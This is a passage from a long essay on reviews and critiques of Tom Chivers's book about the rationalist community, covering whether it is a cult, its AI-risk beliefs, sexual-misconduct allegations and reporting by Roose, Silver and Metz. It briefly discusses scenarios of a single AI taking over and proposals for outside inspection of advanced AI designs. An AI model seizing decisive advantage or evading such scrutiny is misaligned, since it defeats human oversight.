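Chivers concedes most about the people rationalists have associated with online. According to *Discussion thread*, his five-page chapter on the neoreactionaries, a far-right movement hostile to democracy, covers the blogger Mencius Moldbug's posts on Overcoming Bias, a site called More Right, and the neoreactionary Michael Anissimov. Chivers's explanation is that if you promise to discuss any idea politely, you will attract people nobody else will talk to. Aaronson, retelling this part of the book, says that misogynists and white nationalists gathered on rationalist forums because the members debated them when other sites would have banned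 them, and that this hurt the rationalists' reputation. He adds that many rationalists favor open borders and large amounts of aid to poor countries, and that both Alexander and Yudkowsky condemned Donald Trump.

Gavin defends the community by arguing that if LessWrong has 100,000 visitors a month, 1 percent of people are sociopaths, and 99 percent of visitors never comment, the site will have ten sociopathic commenters a month without being any worse than the rest of the world. This assumes that the site gets an ordinary sample of humanity, while Chivers says that its manners attract extremists, which would give it more than its share. Chivers's explanation is more plausible, and more damaging to the rationalists' judgment. But it also supports his case that they aren't a cult, because a group that can't bring itself to ban its worst commenters is not policing what people think.

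Much of the chapter on feminism concerns a comment that Aaronson left on his own blog at the end of 2014. In the passage that Aaronson reprints, Chivers explains that people on the blog were discussing feminism and sexual harassment. Aaronson wrote that as a teenager and young man he had been terrified that a woman might find out he was attracted to her and think him a predator. He had picked up the fear partly from feminist books and from his university's workshops on preventing harassment. It gave him "constant suicidal thoughts", and he once begged a psychiatrist for drugs that would chemically castrate him. So he didn't recognize himself when feminists wrote about the privilege of male nerds, and he said he was only 97 percent in agreement with feminism.

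Chivers thought Aaronson's comment was "a thoughtful and rather sweet remark", made during a long and courteous exchange with a woman who disagreed. Some feminist bloggers read it very differently. One called it "a yalp of entitlement" and accused Aaronson of refusing to accept that women are human beings. Alexander wrote a furious 10,000-word defense of his friend. Its main idea, as Chivers explains it, is that privilege doesn't run along a single line, so society can make both women in science and shy male nerds miserable, in different ways.

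Chivers quotes the accused man's comment at length and describes the conversation around it before he gets to the attack. Few targets of an internet pile-on can have been treated so carefully by a journalist. He is less generous to the other side. He represents the bloggers by their cruelest lines but explains Alexander's argument, and the LessWrong member who praised the chapter said that it gave basically the defense Alexander would have given. Even so, readers can check Chivers's judgment because the comment is still online, which they could not do if a member accused a housemate of pressuring her to stay.

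## How reviewers judged the book and its sympathy

Hardly anyone who reviewed the book in 2019 disputed Chivers's answer to the cult question. Some reviewers agreed with him, some repeated his answer briefly, and many wrote about AI instead. The lack of dispute is weaker evidence that he was right than it might seem, because the reviewers who knew enough about the rationalists to contradict him mostly had friends among them, and the rest knew little beyond what he had told them.

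### Members and friends

Aaronson wrote the most enthusiastic review, calling the book a triumph. He valued it mainly because Chivers asked whether the rationalists' ideas were true. He also admired Chivers's desire to understand a complicated argument and be able to repeat it correctly before attacking it, which seemed to him an anachronism by 2019.

Aaronson had reason to be grateful to Chivers, who had defended him over his comment about feminism. Aaronson writes that the affair taught him who his friends were, and he lists it first among his four reasons for having moved closer to the rationalists. The others are the rapid progress of machine learning, Scott Alexander's blog, and some interesting research papers on AI risk, which began to appear around the time his former student Paul Christiano left quantum computing to work on AI risk. A commenter replied that bad treatment by outsiders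 and good blog posts were fine reasons to join a social club, but not enough reason to join an intellectual movement.

That's a fair criticism, since Aaronson still couldn't say whether AI would threaten civilization even within 500 years. But it also means the rationalists had befriended a man who didn't share their central belief, which strict sects don't usually do.

Peter McCluskey was closer to the community than Aaronson and knew many of the people in the book. The review he posted on his blog on October 24, 2019, is mostly corrections, including the one about utilitarianism, and doesn't discuss whether the community is a cult.

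McCluskey's main correction concerns CFAR. Chivers spends seven chapters on biases, or systematic errors in thinking, and ends with the warning that knowing about biases can make you more biased. McCluskey felt that Chivers then glossed over this problem. It's hard to see why knowing about this bias would help if knowing about the others doesn't. Many insiders regarded CFAR's exercises as the next stage of the community's work on biases, but Chivers describes one of them, the internal double crux, much later in the book and doesn't connect it to that work, so a reader could finish the book without learning what CFAR was for.

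McCluskey also found only vague hints in the book about why other AIs couldn't stop a bad one. Many leading rationalists believe that the first AI to cross some threshold, such as human-level intelligence, would gain a decisive advantage over all its rivals. McCluskey called this controversial, and anyone who rejects it has less reason to fear that a single machine will take over. Chivers also reports a proposal from Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy for treaties requiring companies to submit their most advanced designs to outside scrutiny before switching them on. Chivers worried only that firms might lie. McCluskey was also unconvinced by the proposal, because he thought developers might switch on a promising new version every day, perhaps millions of times in all, and that nobody could inspect that many.

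Where the book fell just short, he mostly blamed the rationalists, who he thought either hadn't found a way to explain their ideas to a broad audience or were confused themselves. He ended by wishing that Chivers and Yudkowsky would write a book together, and called this one a close substitute. He meant it as a compliment, but anyone who suspected Chivers of being too close to his subject could cite it as evidence.

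Other members were pleased and a little surprised. One contributor to *Discussion thread* was impressed by how the book had turned out "given the suspicion many people had". Another recommended it to their parents and read Chivers's sentence about small talk aloud to several people in the office, who thought it fitted them. Aaronson had heard of rationalists giving copies to relatives to explain how they had chosen to spend their lives, even though Chivers examines in it whether they have joined a cult. They must have recognized themselves in the book, though they probably wouldn't have given it to relatives if it had embarrassed them.

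David Wood, a futurist who quotes Yudkowsky in his talks, called the book "friendly, fair-minded, and (occasionally) critical". He already knew about half of the material well, and the book didn't change his mind on any topic. He recommended it partly because it would help readers answer people who belittle the community.

Dan Elton, the regular at LessWrong meetups, thought Chivers had handled the cult question particularly well, but he also listed the community's solstice celebrations and "rationalist ritual" among the things missing from the book. These are odd omissions from a book that asks whether a group is a cult. Plenty of harmless groups have rituals, so describing these might even have helped Chivers's case.

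### What outsiders noticed

Reviewers with no ties to the rationalists mostly wanted to read about AI. Robyn Mak, reviewing the book for Reuters Breakingviews in *Why an AI apocalypse could happen*, found it fascinating and meticulously researched, but counted the chapter on whether the rationalists are a sex cult among its "bizarre" diversions. Mak mentions in parentheses that Chivers doesn't think they are, then complains that the book has little about what anyone is doing to reduce the danger from AI.

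In the *Spectator*, Poole took the question more seriously than most reviewers. He asked whether the rationalists were a millenarian movement or a sex cult, but never told his readers what Chivers had concluded. He then introduced Stuart Russell, whose book he preferred, as "not among the cultists". That joke was about the closest the British press came to dissent that year.

The religious newspaper Church Times used the book as the starting point for an editorial on the ethics of AI, with examples that ranged from satnavs to smart motorways. The editorial did not focus on the rationalist community, even though some people compare the group to a religion.

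The rest of the British coverage is harder to judge from the praise Hachette uses to sell the book, since publishers choose the kindest lines. *The Times* called it "an intellectual history of our times". The *Times Literary Supplement* gave fainter praise, finding Chivers moving on his fears for his children but saying he was following a formula that *Wired*'s chroniclers of Silicon Valley had pioneered in the 1990s. *The Times* also included the book in its best of the year, according to *Tom Chivers in Sunday Times Best Books of the Year*, a notice from his literary agents, Janklow & Nesbit, which quotes a line about the utopias and dystopias that AI might bring. The economist Tyler Cowen, a colleague of Hanson's at George Mason University, gave the book a short notice on Marginal Revolution, with a long excerpt and no opinion of his own.

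General readers liked the book. Of its 429 ratings on Goodreads, 294 are four or five stars and 35 are one or two. A reader who hated it wrote in July 2020 that it would teach people about "various Silicon Valley pseudo tech cults" and next to nothing about AI. Chivers had argued against the word "cult", but the reader didn't say where his argument went wrong.

Tom H., who wrote the most detailed of the hostile reviews, admitted that he disliked the rationalists and called the book "deeply uncritical", half science reporting and half fan letter. He preferred Elizabeth Sandifer's *Neoreaction a Basilisk*, which he thought was equally biased in the other direction but had more ideas. Even he did not say that Chivers was wrong about whether the rationalists are a cult.

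### Scott Alexander as a cult leader

Aaronson gave his own answer to the cult charge, arguing that the self-doubting Scott Alexander made a very unlikely guru. Alexander had also won admirers outside the community, such as the psychologist Steven Pinker, the investor Paul Graham and the presidential candidate Andrew Yang, which Aaronson credited purely to the quality of Alexander's writing.

This view has some merit. If people must have a favorite writer, it's healthier to have one who keeps telling them he may be mistaken. A commenter under the review recalled joining the Slate Star Codex chat server and reading that the good thing about the server, and also the bad thing, was that it wasn't a cult determined to make Alexander's dreams a reality.

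But Aaronson's argument is about a leader's personality, and followers can revere a modest man too. It also concerns the part of the community where coercion was least likely, because Alexander's influence came from a blog, not from employing his readers or living with them.

### Was Chivers a closet rationalist?

Aaronson guessed that critics would say Chivers must secretly be a rationalist, because he understands the rationalists so well, sympathizes with them so much and endorses so many of their views. They would conclude that he can't write about them with any detachment.

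Aaronson replied that this is the kind of book you get if you treat the rationalists as very clever people who might teach you something, not as "monkeys in a zoo". He added that Chivers had still done a journalist's job by constantly challenging the people he met.

The objection is a weak argument against what Chivers says about AI. It repeats the mistake he criticizes in people who psychoanalyze the rationalists. If his reasoning is bad, a critic can show where it fails without considering his sympathies. But on the question of whether the rationalists are a cult, Chivers both reports the evidence and judges it. Readers depend on him for whom he met, what he asked and which answers he chose to print, and they can't repeat his trip to Berkeley to check. His sympathies do matter here, so it's worth examining how hard he pressed the people he interviewed.

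Chivers pushed fairly hard on AI, as he did with his question about the "bad meme". He also included an AI researcher, quoted by Poole, who considered the whole premise silly because destroying the world isn't what "intelligence" means. If Chivers was a closet rationalist, that wasn't obvious to rationalists either. Gavin was disappointed that he relied on surveys for his own estimate of the danger. Gavin thought the arguments for the risk were much better than the arguments against it, and that Chivers had been too modest to say so.

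Still, Chivers didn't pursue some important questions. If studying biases can make people more biased, a community that had spent a decade studying them had a serious problem. Chivers mentions this but doesn't explore it, and he doesn't press the rationalists on why one AI would defeat all the others. McCluskey, an insider, complained about both.

Chivers was gentler about how the rationalists behave. According to *Discussion thread*, his six-page chapter on feminism covers three things: Aaronson's comment, Alexander's theory that few women become programmers because men and women tend to have different interests, and the overreaction to James Damore, whom Google fired in 2017 over a memo on a similar theme. The member who listed them said that this chapter and the one on the far right both read as if Chivers were offering a more nuanced version of bad rumors people might have heard. Chivers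 may be right in all three cases, but in each he challenges the rationalists' accusers.

Chivers could have asked harder questions. Tom H. wanted to know why so many of the conclusions that rationalists reach by reason match what they already preferred. That would have been a good question to ask someone who had just moved into a group house and concluded that polyamory was rational. Tom H. also doubted that it was a virtue to ignore politeness and state the facts as you see them, whereas Chivers had come to like the rationalists' bluntness.

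Aaronson's reply is half right. Chivers tested the rationalists' beliefs, sometimes severely, but he mostly took their side in disputes about their conduct, though that doesn't make him one of them. Gavin, who had feared mockery, was relieved that Chivers "never comments on anyone's appearance", even though Gavin had just quoted Chivers's line about Buck Shlegeris's "excitingly coloured hair". One Goodreads reviewer, Ostap, gave the book four stars but said it had made him think less of the rationalists, who had seemed smarter before he read it.

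### Too much Yudkowsky

Readers who knew the community complained that Yudkowsky takes up too much of the book, and reviews by outsiders suggest they had a point. Mak describes the rationalists as a loose community dedicated to AI safety and credits Yudkowsky's early musings with starting it. Ajit Balakrishnan, in his review *Saving the world from AI?* for the Indian newspaper *Business Standard*, presents them as a Silicon Valley group, led by Yudkowsky, whose mission is to save mankind from the wrong kind of AI. Both reviewers quote Chivers's description of Yudkowsky as "strange, irascible and brilliant". Someone who went to meetups in Toronto because they liked Slate Star Codex would hardly recognize the group from these descriptions.

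Gavin forgave Chivers because the movement is a "huge illegible mess" and one man's essays are much easier to follow. Other readers noticed different simplifications. Andrii Zakharov, also on Goodreads, said the book lumped effective altruists together with rationalists, though in his experience typical members of the two groups have very different personalities. A member on *Discussion thread* was sad to find nothing about the revival of LessWrong, which its new team had announced in June 2017. Chivers had written that the community no longer had a central hub, which was less true by 2019 than in 2016.

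The emphasis on Yudkowsky makes the community look more like a cult than it is, with a single leader and doctrine, and Chivers still concluded that it wasn't one. But it also means that his conclusion is mostly about Yudkowsky's followers. A community with many houses, several employers and nobody in overall charge could contain a small group that obeyed someone else, and a reporter who knew the Sequences thoroughly could still be unaware of that group.

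## The case that the community is a cult or close to one

Andrew Sabisky and David Gerard told Chivers that the rationalists are a cult, and he printed what they said and disagreed. Most later critics who make this charge are not responding to him. On September 8, 2026, a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post had more than a hundred million views within a day. Critics asked where this fear came from, and several said it came from a cult in Berkeley.

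The journalist Max Read wrote about the rationalists in January 2025 and recommended further reading: a Bloomberg investigation by Ellen Huet, an article by Cade Metz and a paper by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres. He didn't mention Chivers. Critics like Read contradict Chivers's verdict without saying where his reasoning went wrong.

Critics who call the community a cult mean different things by the word. Some mean that the fear of AI is a religious belief. Others mean that members depend on one small network for everything and can't easily leave it. Others think that the community isn't a cult itself but keeps producing them. The first claim rests on what members say about AI, the second on arrangements such as housing, and the third on splinter groups, so a critic could be right about one and wrong about the rest.

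### Salvation and doom by machine

Adam Becker, a science writer with a doctorate in astrophysics, makes the fullest argument about the belief in *More Everything Forever* (2025). The rationalists are one of several groups in the book, along with futurists such as Ray Kurzweil and the longtermists, who give great weight to people who might live in the far future. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, sets out the creed Becker thinks they share. In this creed, an AI that starts to improve itself could transform human life in an afternoon. We would get perfect health, immortality and the galaxy if it served human needs, and die if it didn't, so the only task that matters is to get its goals right beforehand. Becker calls this the "ideology of technological salvation".

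The community's ideas about AI resemble religious teachings familiar to people raised in a church, including a version of hell. In the notorious thought experiment Roko's Basilisk, a future AI forever torments the people who knew it might exist and did not help create it.

Other writers portray Yudkowsky as the community's prophet. Watkins (2025), in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, accuses him of mixing up an ordinary human obsession with death and a modern fear of "a techno-deity". The software engineer Ian Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, goes back to Yudkowsky's early writing. According to Huxiu's *性、AI与末日浩劫* (2026), an abridged Chinese translation of Duncan's essay, Yudkowsky wrote an autobiography at about twenty comparing himself to Buffy the Vampire Slayer, who sees the danger while everyone around her carries on as normal. Duncan says that Yudkowsky's technical opinions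 have changed a great deal since then, but that he still feels this way.

Duncan also describes the rituals that Dan Elton had missed in Chivers's book. In December 2025 nearly five hundred people gathered in a Berkeley music hall for the Secular Solstice, which included a band, a choir of twenty-eight and readings. The chandeliers went out one by one. At the darkest point the organizer, Raymond Arnold, sat on the edge of the stage and told the audience, "Guys… I don't think we're gonna make it." Arnold started the festival in 2011 with nineteen friends in a New York apartment, and has described his role as that of a "village priest". This part of Duncan's essay is well sourced, since he links to a report on the ceremony by Interfaith America.

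The comparison with religion has some basis. *Rationalists* (Kleske, 2026), a primer on the movement, is organized under headings such as "A Church of Reason" and "The Creed". But a creed normally tells people what to believe, and people who take the danger from AI seriously disagree widely about how large it is. Arnold put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 50 percent. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said after Coxon's resignation that he put the odds of AI killing everyone within a decade above one in ten. Chivers had settled on 14 percent.

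The defenders' best answer is that a belief can resemble a religious one and still be true, as Chivers told people who psychoanalyze the rationalists. Farrell, who admires Becker's book and doubts that current methods will soon lead to self-improving AI, comes close to granting this. He recalls Max Weber's theory that Calvinists' fear of damnation drove them to work and save, and so helped create modern capitalism, which was real whatever one thinks of damnation. Farrell adds that the people in this community are "very far from stupid" and that most of them are no more hypocritical than anyone else.

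Besides pointing out the resemblance, Becker argues against these groups' ideas. The political scientist Dave Karpf writes in a review that Becker first states the ideas, often more clearly than the groups do, and then attacks the reasoning. Becker's main complaint about the longtermists is that they invent their probabilities. They imagine that 10⁵² people might live one day. A one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of saving them all is then worth an expected 10²⁸ lives, far more than the billion you might save now. The choice of that tiny probability decides the answer, and Becker says the longtermists have very little to base it on.

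This is a good objection, but it weakens longtermism more than it weakens the fear of AI. If Hubinger's odds are anywhere near right, AI is a problem even without counting people who haven't been born yet, though his odds are also a personal judgment.

The weakest replies on both sides skip the reasoning. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, in *More everything forever a new book critique of EA*, expected Becker's book to be "the now familiar leftist critique" and reported that it was. That may be so, but it doesn't show whether Becker is right about the probabilities. In October 2026, Becker released *The AI Doom Sex Cult*, an episode of his podcast Dreaming Against The Machine. Its description promises to explain where the story of AI doom is coming from "and why you shouldn't take it seriously", but the story's origin isn't enough reason to dismiss it.

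Duncan evidently heard this objection, because his follow-up essay, *Who Owns the Machines?* (2026), has a section headed "A reference check is not an ad hominem". He has a point when the public is asked to take somebody's word. Much of the force of Coxon's warning came from who he was and where he had worked, so it was fair to ask about the people he associated with. Asking is less fair when someone has published an argument that anybody can check.

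None of this has much to do with how rationalists treat each other, and many people who can't stand them don't raise the subject. One user of SneerClub, a Reddit forum set up to mock rationalists, told a confused newcomer that the forum's targets were their "bad philosophy, science, and politics" (*r/SneerClub archives*).

### One network for work, housing, money and sex

The charge about social life is more serious, and it doesn't depend on whether AI is dangerous. Duncan describes the rationalists as a social scene in which friendships, grants, and sexual and romantic relationships all run through the institutions that work on AI, though he says they are "not a secret society coordinating over dinner". According to the summary at the top of the Huxiu translation, a member can therefore find it hard to dissent or refuse sex without giving up their whole social network.

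This could easily happen without anybody intending it. A 24-year-old researcher might move to Berkeley for a job at a small nonprofit, rent a room from a colleague, and date a man who works for the foundation that pays her salary. If she broke up with him, or told a reporter that her boss was a bully, she might have to look for a new home, job and friends in the same month. Nobody would have threatened her, and a visitor who asked whether she was free to leave would be told that she was. That makes this the version of the charge that Chivers was least able to rule out.

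Duncan says everything in his essay is heavily documented. Links can show who funds whom, who works where and who has dated whom, but it takes a witness to show that someone was afraid to say no. The best testimony of that kind comes from Huet's investigation. In the passage Read quotes, five women allege that men in the community sexually assaulted them or behaved improperly, and say they often suffered professionally as well as socially afterward. Some spoke anonymously because they feared retribution. Allegations from five people can't establish how common the experience is, but they describe the overlap between private life and career that worries Duncan.

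Duncan has another complaint that is easy to confuse with this one. He thinks that the people who judge whether AI is safe and the people they judge belong to the same circle of forty or fifty acquaintances, with no rules about conflicts of interest. He wants compulsory disclosure, independent replication and outside oversight. Those are sensible requests to make of any clique with influence over policy, even one whose members could leave without losing friends.

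SE Gyges makes a much cruder accusation in *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult* (2026), a thread posted on the same day as Duncan's essay. Gyges expanded the thread in October in *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California* (2026). Most of the evidence is about Yudkowsky's influence, and it is solid. Gyges reproduces posts from 2023 in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, says that Yudkowsky got many people interested in advanced AI, helped DeepMind find funding and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

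The evidence for the "sex cult" is weaker. Gyges quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who wrote of Yudkowsky and his allies that "they're all so deep in their sex cult and their high horse". Gyges takes this to mean that Yudkowsky is in such a cult or running it. Roon didn't say who ran anything or offer any evidence, and in the next post called Yudkowsky "a good man". In the thread, Gyges puts off the sexual part of the case, saying it is easy to prove because "they post about it constantly". Posting about their sex lives shows that people are uninhibited, which Chivers had already reported, but it doesn't show that anyone is being coerced.

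Gyges also dismisses everyone else who works on AI safety as, in effect, a smokescreen for the Berkeley group. On that theory, even a professor in another country who worries about AI and has never met a rationalist is part of the smokescreen, so it's hard to imagine what evidence could count against it.

In November 2026 the *Washington Free Beacon* came closer to a checkable accusation. It reported on a series of Bay Area sex parties where guests agree in advance that others may ignore a "no", though any guest can stop an encounter with a safe word. The organizers' 2023 filing with the state listed three people from the AI industry as managers. The *Beacon* said employees of OpenAI and Anthropic attended in disproportionate numbers, and that critics thought this put professional pressure on women in AI to go.

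Elizabeth Nolan Brown replied in Reason's *AI orgy gossip gets packaged as #MeToo* (2026) that the *Beacon* had not given "even a hint of evidence" that anyone at these companies pressured women to attend. The *Beacon* also didn't report that people discussed the parties at work. She thought the rest was ordinary kink in a region that had been experimenting with sex since the Beats. Brown is right about the missing evidence, but her history is less comforting than she intends, because one of her examples is OneTaste, a company teaching "orgasmic meditation" that has faced accusations of being a cult.

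Sarah Constantin, a rationalist, gave a friendlier account of the same scene in 2017. In a passage that dubsartur quotes in *Weird Internet Communities*, she wrote that the Berkeley community's real core value was "unconditional tolerance of weirdos", and she called the community a haven for outcasts and a paradise for bohemians. Bohemians have long worked, lived and slept with the same few people, as do actors in touring companies. A lecturer who falls out with everyone in a small college town may also lose a job, a house and a marriage at once, but we don't usually call the college a cult.

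This is the best defense of the overlap, and it works up to a point. But a college has a personnel office, and its lecturers probably don't rent their homes from the dean. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows members of several troubled groups, told Brennan that people can have very different experiences of the same organization, and that a major difference is whether they felt secure enough to push back or leave. Brennan, who likes the community and belongs to it, advises its members to keep their work, housing and therapy separate and to have several friends who aren't rationalists, advice they wouldn't need if mixing these things never went wrong.

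### A community that produces cults

Read wrote his newsletter about the Zizians, a tiny group of former hangers-on whom he describes as implicated in at least six murders. On a podcast, he defined rationalism as "something between a movement, a community, and a self-help program", according to the episode notes at Play Podcasts. He didn't claim that it normally leads to violence, but he noticed that several other groups in or near it had also gone badly wrong, and he wanted to know why.

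Read starts from LessWrong's own description of the people it suits: they are curious, want to improve themselves, like working things out with others, will change their minds when they hear a good argument, and are "not afraid to reach weird conclusions". He thinks each of these qualities is good but the combination is dangerous, because it describes somebody who feels inadequate, wants friends, and can be talked into anything by a clever enough speaker.

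Most people have a crude defense against clever speakers. They say "that sounds nuts" and go home, even if they can't find the flaw in the argument. Rationalists regard this as cheating. They feel obliged to refute the argument or accept it, and if they accept it, they are supposed to act on it.

One of Chivers's best pieces of evidence that the community is not a cult is that rationalists welcome objections. Read's theory implies that this openness also makes them vulnerable, because someone who can be argued out of a worldview in an evening can also be argued into one. Their openness protects them better from Yudkowsky, whom they contradict all the time, than from a persuasive housemate.

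Insiders have said much the same. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, some of them harmless, and several people Brennan interviewed thought that the Sequences provide the raw material for a cult. Readers come hoping for an authority who will perfect their minds and give them a part in saving the world. They find mostly ordinary people who know some statistics and some therapy exercises, and a few readers keep looking for such an authority. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew people in two of the groups, told Brennan that rationalists "do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities".

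In *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*, Karpf discusses a conversation with Becker and writes that rationalism as a whole "isn't exactly a cult, but it's not not a cult". He also jokes that rationalism is to Silicon Valley what Scientology is to Hollywood, and reports that Becker didn't laugh because he thought the comparison was simply true.

Karpf's comparison with Scientology is witty but poor. L. Ron Hubbard wanted to be at the top of Scientology's hierarchy, whereas Brennan, who readily criticizes the community's failures, says that Yudkowsky shows little interest in running a cult. He has kept out of the community's organizing since its first group house, discourages people from isolating themselves, and surrounds himself with people who disagree with him. Spencer Greenberg has a more modest explanation for remarks like Karpf's. He guessed on Clearer Thinking that people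 associate five to ten traits with cults, such as unusual shared beliefs and a charismatic leader, and that a group with three or four of them starts to seem "cult-y" even without the others.

The defenders' best reply to Read is that rationalists may be no more dysfunctional than other people. One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that they are just "more interestingly dysfunctional". Abuse and even murder happen everywhere, but a murder motivated by a theory of rational choice gets a long article. Testing this would require comparing the rate of abusive groups among rationalists with the rate among, say, yoga students or startup employees, and neither Read nor Brennan has those figures. The result would also depend on who counts as a rationalist. Half a dozen strange groups would be a lot among the few thousand people who answer LessWrong's surveys, but very few among everyone who has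 ever enjoyed Slate Star Codex.

The community may also attract people who were already in trouble. Brennan found that most members of the dysfunctional groups were in a precarious position, with little money, a mental illness or a family that had cut them off, and some of them might have joined a bad group anywhere. Read could accept this and still argue that a movement that draws in lonely people and teaches them to distrust their own sense that something is crazy has some responsibility for what the next persuasive person does with them. The tolerance that Constantin described makes the problem worse, because a community that welcomes outcasts is slow to turn anyone away.

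## What Kevin Roose, Nate Silver and Cade Metz found among the same people

Kevin Roose, Nate Silver and Cade Metz talked to rationalists themselves, whereas Max Read and Ian Duncan relied mostly on what rationalists had published and what other reporters had found. Unlike Chivers, none of the three set out to write a portrait of the community. Roose's subject is the race between AI companies, Silver's is risk-taking, and Metz's is the influence of an internet ideology on the people who founded the companies. But all three had to decide what to make of people who expect AI to kill everyone, and they did so in different ways.

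### Kevin Roose's "cult books"

Roose's *The AGI Chronicles*, published on October 6, 2026, is a history of the attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer system that can outdo people at almost anything. Roose writes on his website that he drew on more than 150 interviews with insiders at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. On NetGalley (*The AGI Chronicles*, 2026), the American publisher also mentions unpublished company documents and research memos, and promises scenes among the "doomers" at San Francisco's AI safety summits. Roose had much more access than Chivers, who went to Berkeley to meet rationalists, some of whom worked on AI. Roose's access was to AI companies, where some of the staff had grown up reading LessWrong.

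Roose learned his way of working at 19, when he left Brown for a semester to enroll undercover at Liberty University, Jerry Falwell's evangelical college, and wrote his first book, *The Unlikely Disciple*, about it. In a 2025 interview with the writer Jasmine Sun, who was helping him with the AGI book, he described a spring-break mission to Daytona Beach, where he stood outside a nightclub handing pamphlets about Jesus to drunk students. He was afraid of being laughed at, and of converting somebody to a faith he didn't hold. The group converted about two people in a week. One evening a discouraged student said that the trip was really meant to harden the missionaries, not to save anyone. The student thought he was talking to fellow believers, and might not have said this to someone he knew was a reporter.

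Roose's second book followed eight young bankers through their first years on Wall Street. Sun called all of Roose's books, including the new one, "cult books", because they are about intense, devoted young people with "all-consuming worldviews". Roose saw the resemblance but said he hadn't planned it. Sun didn't mean the label as an accusation. If it fits first-year analysts at Goldman Sachs, it describes how absorbing a life is, whether or not people are free to leave it.

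Roose told Sun that he couldn't go undercover in the AI industry because he was by then a well-known *New York Times* columnist. He had thought of asking people to show him their ChatGPT histories for his podcast, but expected them to clean them up first. The same thing had happened with a magazine feature in which people listed what they ate, and once it became popular, they all seemed to eat spirulina for breakfast.

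For an earlier story about YouTube and extremism, Roose looked for somebody who would hand over a complete viewing history, since people misremember what they have watched, and eventually found a man who agreed. A reporter who wanted to know how a group house treated its members could similarly ask for old messages and emails, whereas Chivers worked from conversations and essays.

### What Roose makes of the believers

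The people Roose met at the leading AI companies struggled to care about anything but AI. They had few hobbies and little interest in politics, and if they read a book from outside their field, it was about something like the Manhattan Project. Roose told Sun that AI was "more like a spiritual quest than a job" for them. Sun had asked a friend who worked 100-hour weeks whether the boss required it, and the friend said no, "we just have to, you know?"

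Roose was reluctant to say that the work had made them like this. Many had read LessWrong or Ray Kurzweil when they were young and chose AI because it already fascinated them. Brennan had the same uncertainty about the community's troubled groups.

Sun then asked why so many people in this world had left strict religions, mentioning Yudkowsky, who grew up in an Orthodox Jewish family. Roose called it "an open research question". He thought it was too "pat" to say they had swapped one set of beliefs for another and were behaving just as before. He also criticized skeptics who dismiss AI as a religion. He preferred the sociologist Émile Durkheim's idea of "collective effervescence", the joy of being in a room with people who share your belief in something higher. People get it in church and at sports games, and Roose thought they could also get it in a room full of AI researchers.

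His own guess, which he called wild, was that they wanted a community built around an idea. People who had lost their faith often told him that they missed their friends but not God. He thought this kept many people in religions after they had stopped believing.

Roose's guess about why people join also suggests why they might stay when they would rather leave. A rationalist who came for the friends might stay after she stops believing the argument about AI, because she could lose those friends by leaving. Chivers's concentric circles show who depends most on the community, but Roose's remark better explains what keeps them there.

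In 2025 Roose kept some distance from the insiders' beliefs. He told Sun why they think AI matters more than the Industrial Revolution, then added, "I'm not saying that I buy that". By the end of the book he is less detached. Kirkus Reviews (2026) quotes him as concerned that "we are running out of time to align [the machines] with our values". Like Chivers, he has gone from describing the worry to sharing a version of it, though he doesn't say there that everyone will die.

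The book's publicity repeatedly uses religious language. The Portobello Bookshop's blurb for *The AGI Chronicles* (2026) advertises "messianic claims, cult-like dynamics" and beliefs that can strike newcomers as insane. NPR called its interview *Kevin Roose on the quasi-religious pursuit of artificial general intelligence* (2026). Publishers and headline writers choose such phrases to attract attention, and the ones used here fit badly with what Roose had told Sun about people who dismiss AI as a religion.

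They also refer to the whole AI industry. Kirkus Reviews, which called the book the best single explainer of how AI came about, doesn't mention the rationalists. In the *New Republic* article *Is the Superintelligence Debate Over?*, Bacharach (2026) complains of "avaricious executives who are by turns messianic and apocalyptic". The cast was so large that Bacharach had ChatGPT list the characters. When Poole asked in 2019 whether this was a millenarian movement, he meant an odd group in California. By 2026 critics were using similar words about the heads of some of the richest companies in the world, which makes it easy to overlook a lonely 24-year-old in a Berkeley group house.

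### Nate Silver among the gamblers

Silver played poker for a living before he became known for forecasting elections. *On the Edge* (2024) is about people who take calculated risks, from card players to venture capitalists. He calls them the River and contrasts them with the Village, the academics, journalists and officials who in his view care too much about being on the right side politically. He places rationalists and effective altruists "Upriver", among the people who supply the ideas.

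Silver counts himself as a member of the River, so he could talk to these people as one of them. He thinks they share a trait, decoupling, that Chivers found in rationalists but not in most journalists. Chivers wrote as a translator between these two kinds of people, but Silver belongs to one of them and mostly admires it, so he is a poor fit for the role of an outsider given inside access.

Silver treats AI risk as a forecasting problem. In the chapter "Termination" he considers reasons to put the chance of catastrophe high or low, and he ends up worried but far less certain than Yudkowsky. Chivers did much the same, but he took his 14 percent figure from surveys, while Silver had spent his career estimating odds.

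Silver's main cautionary tale is Sam Bankman-Fried, the effective altruist whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022. Silver interviewed him before and after the collapse. Bankman-Fried believed in taking almost any bet with a high enough average return. Suppose you repeatedly stake all your money on a coin toss that slightly more than doubles it if you win and leaves you with nothing if you lose. Your average winnings grow with every toss, but the chance that you have any money left after ten tosses is 1 in 1,024.

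FTX is a damning example of what can go wrong when people trust a calculation over common sense, as Read accuses rationalists of doing. But most of the people who lost money were its customers, and worries about cults are usually about harm to their own members. Silver wanted to know who gambles well, so he was more likely to notice a reckless trader than a housemate who was unhappy or not free to leave.

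### Cade Metz's article

Metz, a technology reporter for the *New York Times*, had the most trouble getting people to talk. In 2020, while he was working on an article about Scott Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex, Alexander learned that the paper meant to print his real surname and deleted the blog in protest. Many rationalists still hold this against Metz.

On August 4, 2025, the *Times* published Cade Metz's article about the Berkeley rationalists and the religious side of their gatherings, including the winter solstice. Metz quoted Greg Epstein, a Harvard chaplain, who cited the billions of dollars at stake and the lives that the group's "eccentric vision" could transform. Epstein asked how much more "cult-y" it would have to be to count as a cult, and answered, "Not much." But money and influence are a strange test of a cult, because a big AI company would meet it better than a house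 of six people who were afraid to go outside.

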